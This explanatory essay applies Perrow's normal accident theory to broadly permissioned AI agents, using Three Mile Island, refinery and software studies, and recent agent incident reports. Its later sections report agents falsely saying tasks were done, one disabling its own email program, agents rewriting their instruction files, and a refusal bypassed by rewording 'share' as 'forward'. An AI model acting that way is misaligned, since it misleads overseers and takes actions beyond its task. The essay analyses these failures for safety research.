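# Normal accident theory and AI agents with access to many systems

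## What is a normal accident?

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why certain technologies have serious accidents that nobody foresaw, even when the people running them take care. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and presented it fully in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999). He attributed these accidents to two properties of the whole system rather than to a broken part or a careless operator. The parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Perrow mostly studied reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft, but his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) also included software failures as candidates. AI agents, which act on mail, files, code and payments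 through software, are a newer candidate.

### Three Mile Island

A reactor of the Three Mile Island type has two loops of water. The primary loop runs through the radioactive core under high pressure and carries heat from it to the secondary loop, where water boils into steam that drives the turbine. If the secondary loop stops taking heat, the core and the primary loop get hotter and the pressure rises.

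Perrow counted four failures in the Three Mile Island accident. The first came at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical. In Perrow's account, as summarised in an Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents*, perhaps a cup of water leaked from seals in the water-purifying equipment and probably set off a false signal. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did too. A shut-down core still gives off a great deal of heat for days because its fission products keep decaying.

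Emergency pumps started, as designed, to keep the secondary loop supplied, but closed valves blocked both of them. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one, and according to *Physics Today* no one knows why the operators missed the other. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes.

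As heat built up, pressure in the primary loop rose and a relief valve opened to release some of it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. This was the third failure, and cooling water began to drain from the reactor. The fourth failure hid the open valve from the operators. A light on the panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and they took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account of the first day on the website of the group TMIA. About 32,000 gallons, over a third of the coolant, escaped in the first 100 minutes.

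The operators were now working from readings that were correct but misleading. The light correctly showed the state of the power supply. The gauge on the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that cushions the primary loop against shocks, correctly showed that the water in the tank was rising. But the plant had no instrument for the water level around the core, since the vessel was always full in normal running, so the operators inferred from the high level in the pressuriser that water covered the core. They had been trained to avoid a completely full pressuriser, because without its cushion of steam a pressure shock can break pipes, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure fell. The water level dropped below the top of the core, and over half of the core melted.

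Perrow thought the whole core could have melted without the insight of one person who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident. The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

Perrow thought the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures if it had happened by itself. Three of them had happened before, according to his article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The purifying equipment had already been involved in two shutdowns of the plant. One operator knew of about five valves that had been found in the wrong position during the unit's short life. The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once at this one. Only the indicator light was new, and the plant had installed it in response to the relief valve's earlier failure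 there.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found a mixture of human, institutional and mechanical failures, but held that improper decisions by the operating staff had made a serious incident out of one that should have been minor. Perrow disagreed with blaming the operators. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency water in the same way in September 1977, but their reactor was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before it did any damage. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, then spent months debating whether to warn other plants against cutting back the water, because some of them shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressuriser. The firm sent out the new instruction only after Three Mile Island. Several months later another plant followed it, with dangerous results,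 and the rule was changed back to something close to the old one.

That history is good evidence against the charge of plain incompetence, but another part of the record weakens Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor, had described much of this sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977. Perrow replied that the NRC received some 2,000 event reports a year, and that a warning stands out among them only after the accident has happened. This is a fair reply, but it narrows his claim to saying that nobody in the control room could have recognised the accident in time.

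### Complexity and coupling

The first of Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity, is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unseen or not quickly understood. Its opposite is linear interaction, in which one step leads to the next in the expected order. *Accidents, Normal* includes his list of the characteristics of each.

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
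|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spaced apart |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

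In a common-mode connection, several parts depend on the same thing, so one fault can disable or mislead all of them at once. Engineers also call the result a common-cause failure. The Three Mile Island operators relied on indirect information when they judged how much water was in the core by the water in another tank.

Parts of a system can interact just because they are close together. Perrow's example is an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which was going up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, flowed faster, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines. The crew then fought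 the fire with water hoses, which spread the oil.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow classed the building of F-16 fighter planes as linear and universities as complex. He also insisted that the difference is one of degree, since linear interactions far outnumber complex ones even in the most complex systems. Complex interactions can arise by accident from a system's layout, but they can also be built in deliberately and then forgotten because they so rarely occur.

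The second property, tight coupling, is the absence of slack, so a change in one part affects others before anyone can intervene. Perrow describes it in terms of time and room for manoeuvre.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Fixed order of steps | Order of steps can change |
| One way to reach the goal | Alternative ways available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment, staff | Slack available |
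| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups turn up by chance |
| Few substitutes, all planned | Substitutes turn up by chance |

The difference in slack can be a matter of minutes. In the Babcock and Wilcox design, the steam generators could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, while operators of two rival designs had 15 or 30 minutes. A loosely coupled system also has enough slack for people to improvise a recovery with whatever is available, whereas in a tightly coupled one they depend largely on safety devices that somebody thought of beforehand.

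Crossing the two properties gave Perrow a chart with four cells.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose** | Assembly line | University |

Perrow expected system accidents in systems that combine unexpected interactions with tight coupling, as a nuclear plant does. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate the failure once part of it gives way, but everyone understands what is happening. An assembly line has neither property, since a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and the line can stop while someone fixes it. A university is full of unexpected interactions and even values them, but it is loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or retract a bad decision.

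Systems can move around the chart. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow air lanes put distance between aircraft. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

Perrow argues that better management does not solve the problem for systems that, like nuclear plants, combine unexpected interactions with tight coupling. Unexpected interactions call for decentralised control, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what is going on. But tight coupling calls for centralised control, because a fast-spreading failure needs a drilled and coordinated response. *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations: Six Perspectives*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, presents this as a dilemma. No organisation can be centralised and decentralised at the same time, it argues, so a system that needs both cannot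 be controlled effectively however its managers arrange it. Researchers who study high reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few serious accidents, reply that some organisations do manage both.

### System accidents, component failures and catastrophes

A normal accident, which Perrow also called a system accident, is caused by the unanticipated interaction of two or more failures, each of which people could have handled alone. Component failure accidents are far more common. They follow from one failure, or from several linked in a way the designers expected. The distinction does not depend on how much damage the accident does. Researchers at SINTEF applied it to the rail disaster at Åsta in Norway and could not make a strong case for a system accident, because people already knew that trains sometimes pass a signal at danger and that this could end in a catastrophe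 on a single track without automatic train control.

Standard safety analysis handles component failures well because an analyst can consider how each part might fail, one part at a time. Combinations of failures are harder to analyze because there are so many. A system of 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three. Most of these are harmless, but nobody can examine them all to find the few that are not. Operators at Three Mile Island trained only for accidents that the designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause.

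Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he considered them inherent in the system. He said the word did not refer to how often they happen, though it has misled many readers. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in *Normal Accidents*. His view of their frequency changed. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. In the book he called system accidents uncommon, even rare.

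He also narrowed the category over time. *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excluded Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which he attributed to management failures. The stricter test fits poorly with his own model case, Three Mile Island, because he had written in 2001 that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claimed in the same work that trying harder would not have prevented an accident forever. A single accident cannot establish that claim, and how to establish it remains a problem for the theory.

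Perrow did not count Bhopal as a normal accident either. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in that Indian city leaked toxic gas and killed, by the range he gives, between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He classed it as an avoidable accident in which designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. He was struck that there had been only one Bhopal, even though hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had existed for decades. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. They were not, because a catastrophe also requires a large volume of poison, wind in the wrong direction, and people nearby in flimsy houses who have had no warning. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England wrecked part of the town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and most of the townspeople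 were away shopping.

So a severe outcome depends on both the accident and what happens to be around it. A long record without catastrophe may reflect a safe system, or a dangerous one that has so far failed only when few people were nearby.

Perrow concluded that if a system is complex and tightly coupled and could kill hundreds of people at once or poison large areas of land, its owners should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. In 1984 he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group, according to a review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985). For other systems he proposed milder steps, such as making owners bear the full cost of accidents and moving plants away from cities. He pointed out that the engineering does not require pools of spent fuel to sit on top of reactors. He later came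 to favour modular design, which breaks a large system into units that engineers can test separately and keeps a failure in one from spreading to others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his two properties but find him too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding backup parts.

### Agents and their permissions

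An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change other systems, with little step-by-step human direction. The model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a mail search or a bank transfer, and fills in the details. Ordinary software reads the call, carries it out on the real system and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next call. A task may take a few of these rounds or many.

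Mail servers and banks accept requests only from authorised users, so the software attaches a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that shows who authorised the request. The credential carries permissions. Each permission allows a kind of action on a system, such as reading a mailbox or making payments up to a certain limit. Least privilege is the rule that an agent should hold only the permissions its current task requires. For example, an agent that files expense receipts needs to read one mailbox and write to one folder. A broadly permissioned agent holds standing permissions on many systems, beyond what any single task needs. This is convenient because nobody has to stop and grant access each time the work changes.

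Perrow gave a reason not to assume that connected computers will behave like a reactor. At the start of 2000, when many people feared that date errors would bring down computers everywhere, there were many failures, but they stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory fits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. A firm's mail, shared files and payment system look like separate systems of this kind, but an agent with permissions on all three adds a connection between them.

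Suppose such an agent tidies a shared folder and archives the current price list by mistake, which anyone could fix in a minute. A billing program that cannot find the current list uses last year's without warning, a flaw that has never mattered before. That afternoon the same agent works through customer complaints, compares invoices with the old prices, and sends several hundred wrong refunds. If the agent had not had permission to make payments, the first two faults would have produced only some confusing invoices and a phone call.

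Better models should make the first mistake less often. But each further permission adds ways for a small mistake to combine with a small flaw, and the number of possible combinations may grow faster than the mistakes decline. An accident that happens in one task in ten million is a negligible risk to any single user, but it will almost certainly happen to someone once agents have carried out a hundred million tasks. Wider permissions could therefore make rare and severe accidents likely even while single errors become rarer.

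## Can the theory be tested, and what have tests found?

Researchers have argued about normal accident theory far more often than they have tested it. Seventeen years after Perrow's book appeared, Frederick Wolf wrote in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests of the theory's validity. Others have since applied the theory to AI. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to comprehend and so leads to more normal accidents. Because this prediction is derived from the theory, it can be no more reliable than the theory itself.

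### Hopkins's objections

Hopkins (1999) raised five objections in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argued that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined, which makes it unclear what the theory covers. He also argued that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, that attempts to expand it have replaced it, and that it has very little relevance to policy.

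Perrow would have accepted the first objection, since he thought component failure accidents were far more common than normal accidents. The theory can still be true if it explains only a few accidents, but it is less useful. If a firm's agents do most of their damage through single mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, the firm would learn little from the theory about most of its losses.

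A more serious criticism is that the theory is vague. Perrow listed the characteristics of complex and tightly coupled systems but gave no scale for adding them up, so two careful people can rate the same system differently. SINTEF encountered this problem with Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform where a well blew out. The staff who planned the work on the well did not consider it particularly complex or dangerous, which would place the platform with dams, among tightly coupled systems whose parts interact predictably. The events of the blowout suggest more complex interactions. When gas began to escape through the seabed, the crew had to guess at the cause from vague signs, such as the absence of an expected rise in pressure. They needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but it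 was off because it too might have ignited the gas.

SINTEF concluded that complexity can increase during an accident. The organisational theorist Karl Weick had made a similar point about the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, where crowding, poor visibility and misunderstood radio messages made the airport more complex and more tightly coupled than on an ordinary day. This makes the theory hard to test. Someone who rates a system before an accident may miss the complexity that mattered, but waiting until afterwards doesn't help, because a rating proves nothing if the rater already knows the outcome.

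On the third objection, SINTEF cites Hopkins's finding that most recent major accidents were not caused by a mismatch between a system's properties and how centralised its management was. This finding weakens the theory only if the theory is meant to explain major accidents in general, and Perrow did not claim that it does.

The fourth objection concerns additions to the theory from organisational sociology, including ideas about interest groups and power. Perrow welcomed such additions in *Accidents, Normal* and credited the political scientist Scott Sagan with showing how limited rationality and rivalry between groups had made accidents more likely in the American nuclear weapons system. Hopkins has a point, though. If an accident happened because two departments would not share what they knew, their rivalry explains most of it and the complexity of the equipment may explain very little.

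Sagan also tested the theory, in a way, by comparing how well it and the theory of high reliability organisations explained the accidents and near misses he had found in the nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, high reliability theory explained them less well. Yet *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* cites nuclear weapons as a complex and tightly coupled system with a very low accident rate, and counts this against Perrow's theory. Both sides can use the same system as evidence because Perrow's theory does not predict how many accidents there will be.

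In a later paper, *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins (2014) went further and concluded that the theory "fails to explain any real accident". He also thought it impossible to identify any real high reliability organisations with which to test the theory's main rival.

### Could any evidence count against it?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, gave two reasons to think that no observation could refute the theory. First, a record without normal accidents doesn't rule out a future one. Second, whether a normal accident has happened depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, so an analyst can always draw it to get either answer. They argued that the theory should still be taught because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true.

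The first problem affects any claim that something will happen eventually, and claiming a rate instead avoids it. If an agent completes *n* similar, independent tasks without an accident, its true accident rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty million tasks without an accident would therefore put the rate below about one in ten million. That would refute a claim that one task in a million ends in an accident, though not a claim that an accident will happen someday. Perrow's 1981 forecast of serious accidents in American nuclear power was a claim of the refutable kind, because five years of records could have refuted it.

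Deciding what counts as part of the system is harder. The agent that archived a price list later sent out several hundred wrong refunds. If the system is the agent alone, the agent made a filing mistake and then worked correctly from bad data. If the system also includes the billing program and the payment account, several failures interacted in a way nobody expected, and the case is further evidence for the theory.

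Researchers on high reliability organisations offered air traffic control and aircraft carriers as counterexamples to the theory, since they considered both to be complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues replied that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Those are good reasons, but they came after the safety records were known. If researchers can reclassify systems at that point, no safe system can count as evidence against the theory.

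Perrow excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez from the category of normal accidents, because large mistakes had made them avoidable. A March 2000 review of *Normal Accidents* in *MIT Technology Review*, however, said that all four had borne out his warnings "perfectly".

This concession shows that the theory can exclude cases, including famous ones that would have drawn attention to it. But it also removes much of the evidence that complexity and coupling lead to catastrophe. Three Mile Island still counts, but it was only a near catastrophe. The test for excluding cases is also not very firm, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find large mistakes behind most accidents. The concession therefore answers the charge that the theory explains everything, but it lends some support to Hopkins's complaint that the theory explains very little.

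Perrow also pointed out a flaw in accident investigations that applies to his own case studies. After an accident, investigators find conditions A and B at the plant and blame them, but nobody looks at the plants that had A and B but no accident. A better test would start with a whole group of plants, score each one, and then count the accidents.

### The refinery studies

Wolf did this for oil refineries, and *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how he scored complexity. He treated each refinery as a set of process units joined by links and nodes. The links were pipes carrying raw material, products and waste. The nodes were the points where pipes and units connect and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, links and nodes, together with knowledge of the refining process,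 to build an index representing the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. The number of possible states grows very quickly as parts are added. For example, ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have over a million.

Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. Perrow was pleased with this research, which he thought had measured complexity and coupling effectively and extended the theory.

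Coupling is harder to measure from a plan of the pipes. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) used a refinery's available resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling. Across 70 US refineries in 1993–97, he found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between available resources and the number of accidental releases. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers working under budget pressure as well as from the manufacturing process.

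*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related paper on 70 refineries in the same period, still found the relationship between resources and releases after controlling for complexity and coupling. It also found a relationship between resources and the rate of recorded injuries. Capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with releases or injuries, which surprised the researchers.

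These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a refinery with more units and pipes has more things that can leak. Component failures would rise with Wolf's index even if no two failures interacted, and the count of releases does not distinguish between a single corroded pipe and an accident like Three Mile Island, in which several failures interacted. Perrow insisted that complexity is not the same as size, but an index built from the numbers of units, links and nodes will tend to rise with size.

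The findings on resources are open to the same doubt. A refinery short of money may have less slack, as Wolf proposed, but it may also have worn equipment and tired staff, which cause ordinary accidents. The link with injuries suggests the second explanation, since most workplace injuries do not need a hidden interaction between failures. A relationship that persists after the researchers controlled for complexity and coupling is also evidence that something else matters.

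The refinery studies therefore make it plausible that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents, but they do not show that the extra accidents are system accidents or that such accidents are inevitable.

### Measuring complexity in software

Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, tried to measure complexity in computer systems, where Perrow's theory had hardly been used. He wanted designers to be able to apply his measure to the written requirements, before anyone had built the system. He drew those requirements as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. He picked the three of Perrow's characteristics that he could see in such a graph: how interconnected the parts are, how many share a common connection, and how many controls interact. He then proposed 15 measures of them.

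One of these, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a graph. For a simple connected graph, it equals the number of arrows minus the number of nodes, plus two. Four nodes joined in a row by three arrows score 1, while the same nodes joined by seven arrows score 5. Another measure counts the arrows leaving a node, as a sign of common-mode connections.

To test whether the measures reflected users' experience, Sammarco recruited 32 volunteers from his institute to operate a simulated system for controlling office lights. It had five sensors, automatic and manual controls, and functions for handling faults. Each volunteer completed three sets of tasks in a more complex version and a simpler one. Half started with the complex version and half with the simpler one, so that practice would not favour either. They rated the system from 1 to 5 for predictability, usability and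 how easily they could observe its state. Sammarco combined these ratings with notes by observers who did not know the purpose of the study. He discarded the data of four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks when the observers' notes suggested otherwise.

| Median rating | More complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.4 to 2.6 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
| Observability | 3.8 to 4.1 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
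| Usability | 3.8 to 4.0 | 4.3 to 4.7 |

The ranges cover the three sets of tasks. Predictability suffered most, which is consistent with Perrow's idea that complexity surprises people. Five of the 15 measures passed Sammarco's threshold for a correlation with the ratings. A version of cyclomatic complexity had the strongest correlation, at 0.54, and the other four were between 0.27 and 0.32.

Sammarco acknowledged that he had studied only one system and a fairly uniform group of people, most of them technically trained, and that he did not know whether the same five measures would work elsewhere. The scores also could not predict outcomes. The study did not count accidents, and it did not measure coupling, since its three characteristics all concern complexity. It does show that researchers can score complexity from a design, and that people find a system with a higher score harder to predict.

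### What a test on agents would need

Researchers would have to score complexity and coupling before they knew about any accidents, because hindsight can change the assessment. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a toxic release. They then returned, found "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. For an agent, researchers could start scoring complexity by mapping every system it can read or change and counting the connections much as Sammarco did. Coupling needs a separate score, such as how long people have to stop or reverse each kind of action. The same document should define the system's boundary and include scores for normal operation and, because of what happened on Snorre A, for operation with parts out of order.

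They would also need to count exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which an accident could have happened. The result depends on what they count as an occasion. Karlene Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues objected that one can imagine a possible failure every second, so an organisation with an accident every day would qualify. They recommended accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. For agents, the obvious units are completed tasks and tool calls, counted for groups doing the same kind of work.

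Even a good accident rate can mislead when the worst losses are rare. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared recorded losses from nuclear accidents, per plant and year of operation, with the losses that formal safety assessments predicted. Losses above $1 billion were extremely unlikely according to the assessments, but in the records a loss ten times as large was only about five times as rare, and losses had no apparent upper limit. The average loss therefore depends mostly on the few largest accidents, which a short record will probably miss. The gap between predicted and recorded losses could arise because analysts overlook combinations of failures, but it could equally come from bad management that the assessments left out.

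Comparing accident rates would require a large number of tasks. If broadly permissioned agents have twice as many accidents per task as agents with narrow permissions, a study with equal numbers of tasks in each group would need about 70 accidents in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At one accident per million tasks in the narrow group, each group would need about 23 million tasks. Near accidents would give researchers more data. Aviation in the United States has collected reports of them since 1975, through a scheme that protects people who report from punishment except in extreme cases, and *Normal Accidents* puts the number at over 4,000 reports a year. But reporting habits differ. Perrow found European chemical firms more willing than American ones to discuss their problems, so a comparison of voluntary reports would have made the more open firms look more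 dangerous.

Finally, the study needs a rule for deciding which accidents are system accidents, and the people who apply it should not know which permissions the agent had. The rule could require at least two failures that staff or software could have handled separately, combined in a way that no earlier risk assessment had described. This is easier to test with agents than with reactors, because researchers can copy the systems involved, introduce one failure at a time, and run the task repeatedly to see whether any single failure causes the damage. They can also give the same model the same tasks with randomly assigned permissions, which nobody could do with refineries. If Perrow is right, system accidents per task should rise most where complexity is high and coupling is tight. If only component failures rise, the results can be explained more simply by the fact that an agent with more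 permissions has more things to break.

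## Does access to many systems make an agent's behaviour interactively complex?

Sammarco could count the connections in a system before anyone built it because the written requirements listed them, but nobody can write such a list for an agent with many permissions. Ordinary software moves data between systems along paths that a programmer fixed. A script that copies invoices from a mailbox into an accounting program will never open the staff calendar, whatever the invoices contain. An agent with access to all three may open the calendar because an invoice mentions a meeting.

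The difference arises because the result of each tool call influences the agent's next call. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use this loop to distinguish agents from other uses of a language model. What an agent reads in one system can therefore change what it does in another, even if nobody designed a link between the two.

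Like an agent, a clerk with the same access decides what to open next, so an agent that takes over exactly one clerk's accounts adds no new links. It does add links when it replaces a script, or when it takes over the work of several people whose permissions the firm had kept separate. In the example of the wrong refunds, a person employed to tidy shared folders would probably not have had access to the payment account.

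### Failures between working systems

A connection can fail even when the systems at both ends work. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied cloud failures in which each system met its own specification but the systems made different assumptions about each other. In one Google outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that the system handling user identities was using zero resources. The quota program treated zero as the expected load and cut the system's quota. The outage spread to Gmail and YouTube.

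The researchers read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and judged that 11 (20 per cent) described failures of this kind. Their median length was 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. The researchers also studied seven open-source programs that firms often run together. They collected 1,428 serious, resolved issues that named at least two of the programs, took a random sample of 360, and found 120 interaction failures. In another 26, one system had failed and the other had not handled the failure.

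Neither proportion applies to software failures in general, because cloud companies usually publish only their worst incidents and the open-source issues were found by searching for ones that named two programs. But the study is good evidence that connections between sound parts can themselves cause failures. Developers also test these connections much less than the parts. Only 6 per cent of the integration tests for Spark, a widely used data-processing program, covered the other systems it depends on.

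It is weaker evidence for Perrow's theory, because a single mismatch between two programs can cause one of these failures, while a normal accident needs at least two failures that interact. Most of the failures were also easy to notice, since 89 of the 120 crashed something or stopped a job. Spark, for example, required file sizes to be zero or more, and its jobs failed when a storage system gave the size of compressed files as −1. An agent may instead keep working despite the mismatch, because a language model can produce a plausible next step from almost any text.

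### Indirect information and limited understanding

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes this happening in a personal assistant that Wu built and ran. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, a store of notes, and connections to WhatsApp and Discord. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks. All of them had escaped the automatic checks, and Wu classified them with the help of an AI model but without an independent reviewer. They are therefore better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they happen.

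In one incident, a malformed character in text from the web caused a request to fail. A logging mistake put the error message where findings from the user's notes should have been in the next step's input. The model at that step wrote an analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it as a routine digest.

An agent knows about other systems only from the text its tools return, much as the operators at Three Mile Island knew about the relief valve only from a light. The longest failure in Wu's record was a backup that did not work for 60 days. The operating system had blocked the backup program's access to the disk, and it also blocked the tools meant to find the cause. Those tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded the empty output as normal. Six explanations proved wrong before the operating system's log showed what had happened.

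The person supervising an agent is a further step removed from the systems it uses, because the agent's report may be all that person sees. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat, files and the ability to run commands, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent that was trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. Uptime Institute's *Solving complex systems failure* (2023) recounts Perrow's much earlier view that automation could help people manage operations but could also hide what was really going on.

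Still, information about office software is usually more direct than information about a reactor. Nobody could look into the core at Three Mile Island, but an agent or supervisor with access to the payment ledger can check whether a refund went out. Much of the indirectness in office software arises because agents and supervisors don't check records that are available to them.

Limited understanding is harder to fix. Small changes in wording can change what an agent does, and nobody can list in advance which ones matter. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent refused to "share" emails containing sensitive data but complied when asked to "forward" them.

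Wu's assistant had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the further checks, as they stood before each incident, would not have fully caught any of them. This is partly because the review covered only failures that had escaped detection. It is more informative that in 12 of the 15 cases nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70 per cent of the silent failures.

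### Interacting controls and feedback loops

One of Wu's incidents comes close to what Perrow meant by an unplanned interaction. After finishing a task, the agent saved a note about it under a file name that the surrounding software reserved for another purpose. Any text in that file switched on a routine that instructed the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another part of the software removed this code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours the agent answered every message from the user with the code, so the user received nothing. Every part worked as its designers intended, but the agent's notes and the software's controls happened to share a folder, much as the oil tank on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* was next to the pump room.

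Safety devices can interact in the same way. When the assistant's message gateway went down for nine hours, three separate alarms failed to reach anyone. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A monitor recorded a warning but did not send it, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway was running.

Feedback loops form easily because an agent reads from many of the places it writes to. In Wu's system, a technical alert went into the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's design, and the model replied with made-up instructions for giving a system program full access to the disk. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instruction files, which the software reloaded every turn. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes two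 more loops from that study. Researchers induced two agents to relay messages to each other indefinitely, and agents kept saving large attachments until the mail server stopped working, although each individual save was reasonable.

Ordinary software also has loops. Tang and colleagues describe a program that requested computing resources from another every half second. When the second program took longer than that to respond, the first repeated its unanswered requests and added new ones, until it had made more than 4,000. Engineers can find such a loop by examining the two programs together, but a loop that runs through an agent may depend on which old message or file the agent happens to read.

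### Shared models as a common-mode connection

An agent that handles mail, invoices and payments normally uses one model for all of them. If it mistakes one supplier for another with a similar name, the email, the ledger entry and the payment will all agree, and a clerk who compares them will find nothing wrong. When three people split this work, they are less likely to make the same mistake, so comparing their records can reveal it.

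Dividing the work between several agents does not restore that check if they all run on the same model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents construct portfolios by different methods and review one another's work. The paper warns that the 21 methods could turn into "a single hidden bet" if these agents and the chief agent above them share a model. The danger is mainly in the reviews, because conventional software does the portfolio calculations.

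*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much independence is lost when agents run the same model. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means that their mistakes were unrelated and 1 that they always made them together. A group of *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

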